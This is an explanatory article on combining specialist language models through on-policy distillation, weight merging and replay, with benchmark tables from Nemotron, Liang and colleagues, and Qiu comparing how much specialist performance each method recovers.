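### When teacher and student are too different

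Nvidia trained more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra and distilled them into a student model in two rounds. Some of the second-round specialists started from the improved student. The last column shows how much of the gap between the student and its specialist the two rounds closed.

| Benchmark | After joint RL | After distillation | Specialist | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173 |
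| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88 |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17 |

The student surpassed its specialist on Terminal Bench, perhaps because what it learned from office tasks helped with data science. It gained little on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in many subjects. The specialist for that test had trained on a large set of reasoning examples from another model. A teacher can correct only what the student writes, so it can't pass on a line of reasoning that the student almost never starts.

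A short period of SFT on the specialists' data can help the student write answers that the specialists can usefully correct. On BrowseComp, Nvidia's student scored 44.4 with this warm-up and 33.0 without it. On GDPval, which tests office work, it scored 46.7 with the warm-up and 35.3 without. The warm-up hardly helped on Humanity's Last Exam (26.7 with it, 26.3 without). The warm-up is also a case of SFT after RL, but Nvidia kept it very light and reports little loss in unrelated areas. Distillation then recovered most of that loss.

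A stronger teacher can give worse results if it wasn't trained from the same starting model as the student. In *MOPD*, replacing the mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B lowered the overall normalised score from 0.937 to 0.600. When the loss was computed on top tokens, the run collapsed at around step 18 and finished at −1.19, far below the starting model.

### Merging before distillation

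Liang and colleagues proposed a different way to bring the student and its teachers closer. They trained six specialists from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra pretraining, using large-scale SFT followed by RL. The specialists moved so far from this starting model that ordinary distillation worked badly. Before distilling, Liang and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the starting model and all six specialists, and used the result as the student.

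The method also chooses prompts that the specialist answered correctly and the starting model got wrong, and brings back prompts that the student fails during training. The loss weights each teacher equally. If an ability still lags, the method merges the student with the relevant specialist again, then runs a final ten updates to improve that ability.

| Method | Average score | Specialists' gain recovered (%) |
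|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0 |
| Averaging all the weights | 70.96 | 24.1 |
| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0 |
| TIES, the best weight merge | 71.61 | 42.3 |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier method | 72.95 | 79.8 |
| Full method | 73.57 | 97.0 |
| Specialists, each on its own tasks | 73.67 | 100 |

TIES keeps only the largest weight changes from each specialist and settles conflicts where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the starting model on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 10.7% of the gain.

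The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists were only 3.57 points better than the starting model on average, so the gap between 97.0% and 79.8% is about 0.6 points. Most of the benchmarks are also private. On a public set of five domains with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the full method recovered 97.5% and IM-MOPD recovered 94.1%.

The tests of the method's individual parts are still useful because they used the same specialists and training budget. The method without its final ten updates recovered 91.3%. Starting from the original model instead of the merged one reduced this to 71.4%, and choosing prompts at random reduced it to 77.4%. Averaging the loss over all tokens reduced it to 60.7%, because specialists whose tasks need long answers dominated training. Giving agent tasks extra weight didn't improve results on those tasks.

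### A teacher for everything else

Specialists cover only the abilities their developers chose, and distillation could damage the rest. Nvidia therefore used the pre-distillation model as the teacher for areas without a specialist. In the second of a later model's two distillation stages, an alignment specialist received 30% of the prompts, three vision and video specialists received 20% each, and a frozen copy of the model from the first stage received the remaining 10% (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

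At first the student and the frozen copy give every token the same probability, so the copy has no effect. If the student's probability for a token later falls to 30% while the copy's is still 50%, the signal is log(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, which pushes the student's probability back up. This works like an ordinary KL penalty, but on prompts outside the new tasks.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of a similar copy, made from their merged student. Without it, recovery fell from 91.3% to 60.8%, and the KL divergence from the merged student rose above 0.3 instead of levelling off at about 0.12. The result shows that limiting drift helped the student combine its teachers. But the copy's prompts and the tests came from the same six domains as the specialists, so the result is weaker evidence about abilities outside those domains.

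### Replay when earlier teachers are gone

Joint distillation needs all the specialists at once. Qiu studied what to do when they become available one at a time and a developer can't keep the old ones. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teachers were five public models trained from it for logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, used in that order.

Qiu's form of replay stores prompts from earlier domains but no answers. At the start of each stage, the software freezes a copy of the student. The student then answers new prompts with the new specialist as its teacher, and occasionally answers an old prompt with the frozen copy as its teacher. The developer never has to keep more than one earlier model, but the copy can pass on only the abilities the student still had when the copy was made.

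The table shows the average over 14 benchmarks after all five stages.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 35.72 |
| Specialists in sequence, no replay | 42.87 |
| Replay, steps divided among earlier domains | 46.66 |
| Replay, seven steps per earlier domain in every stage | 48.95 |
| No replay, final repair by saved models from all stages | 48.64 |
| All five specialists at once | 49.02 |
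| TIES merge of the five specialists, no distillation | 52.29 |

With seven steps for each earlier domain, replay did as well as saving a model from every stage or having all the specialists at once. Qiu treats differences below about 0.46 points as noise. When the earlier domains had to share seven steps per stage, each got fewer and fewer, and safety was replayed only once. Giving each domain a fixed number of steps avoids this, but the total number of replay steps then grows with the square of the number of stages. Five stages need 70 steps, and ten would need 315.

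Part of the forgetting was again a change in format. After the mathematics stage, the student put most of its answers in a box, as mathematics datasets require. Its score on a logic test called MuSR fell from 46.74 to 35.58 because the scoring program read only the last line containing "answer:". The safety stage did more damage. Without replay, it lowered the average over the logic, mathematics and code tests from 49.10 to 39.52, and the average only partly recovered during the instruction-following stage.

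The best result came from merging weights without distillation. This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, whose best merge recovered well under half of the specialists' gain. The results probably differ because Qiu's specialists differed from the student by at most 0.5% of the overall size of its weights, which is the easiest case for merging. Merging can also lose a particular ability while the average score looks good. When Qiu applied TIES one stage at a time, the average was 50.42, but the model responded safely to only 19.6% of a set of harmful prompts.

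An earlier checkpoint can also help recover performance that a model lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Qiu describes an experiment in which fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents lowered its IFEval score from 85 to 79. Distillation from the earlier model on unrelated prompts raised the score to 83.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Self-distillation fine-tuning needs example answers but no specialist model. The teacher is the model with a demonstration added to its prompt, and the student is the same model without the demonstration. If the demonstration raises the probability of the right command from 5% to 60%, the student gets a signal of log(0.6/0.05), or 2.48, when it samples that command. Because the student still learns from its own answers, it should forget less than it would by copying the demonstrations.

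The method works only if the model can use a demonstration in its prompt. As in other on-policy distillation, the student must also sometimes sample the right command before the teacher can reinforce it. Qiu notes that existing versions for sequential tasks use the previous stage's model as the teacher, but only on data from the new task, so a developer would still need replay to protect older abilities directly.
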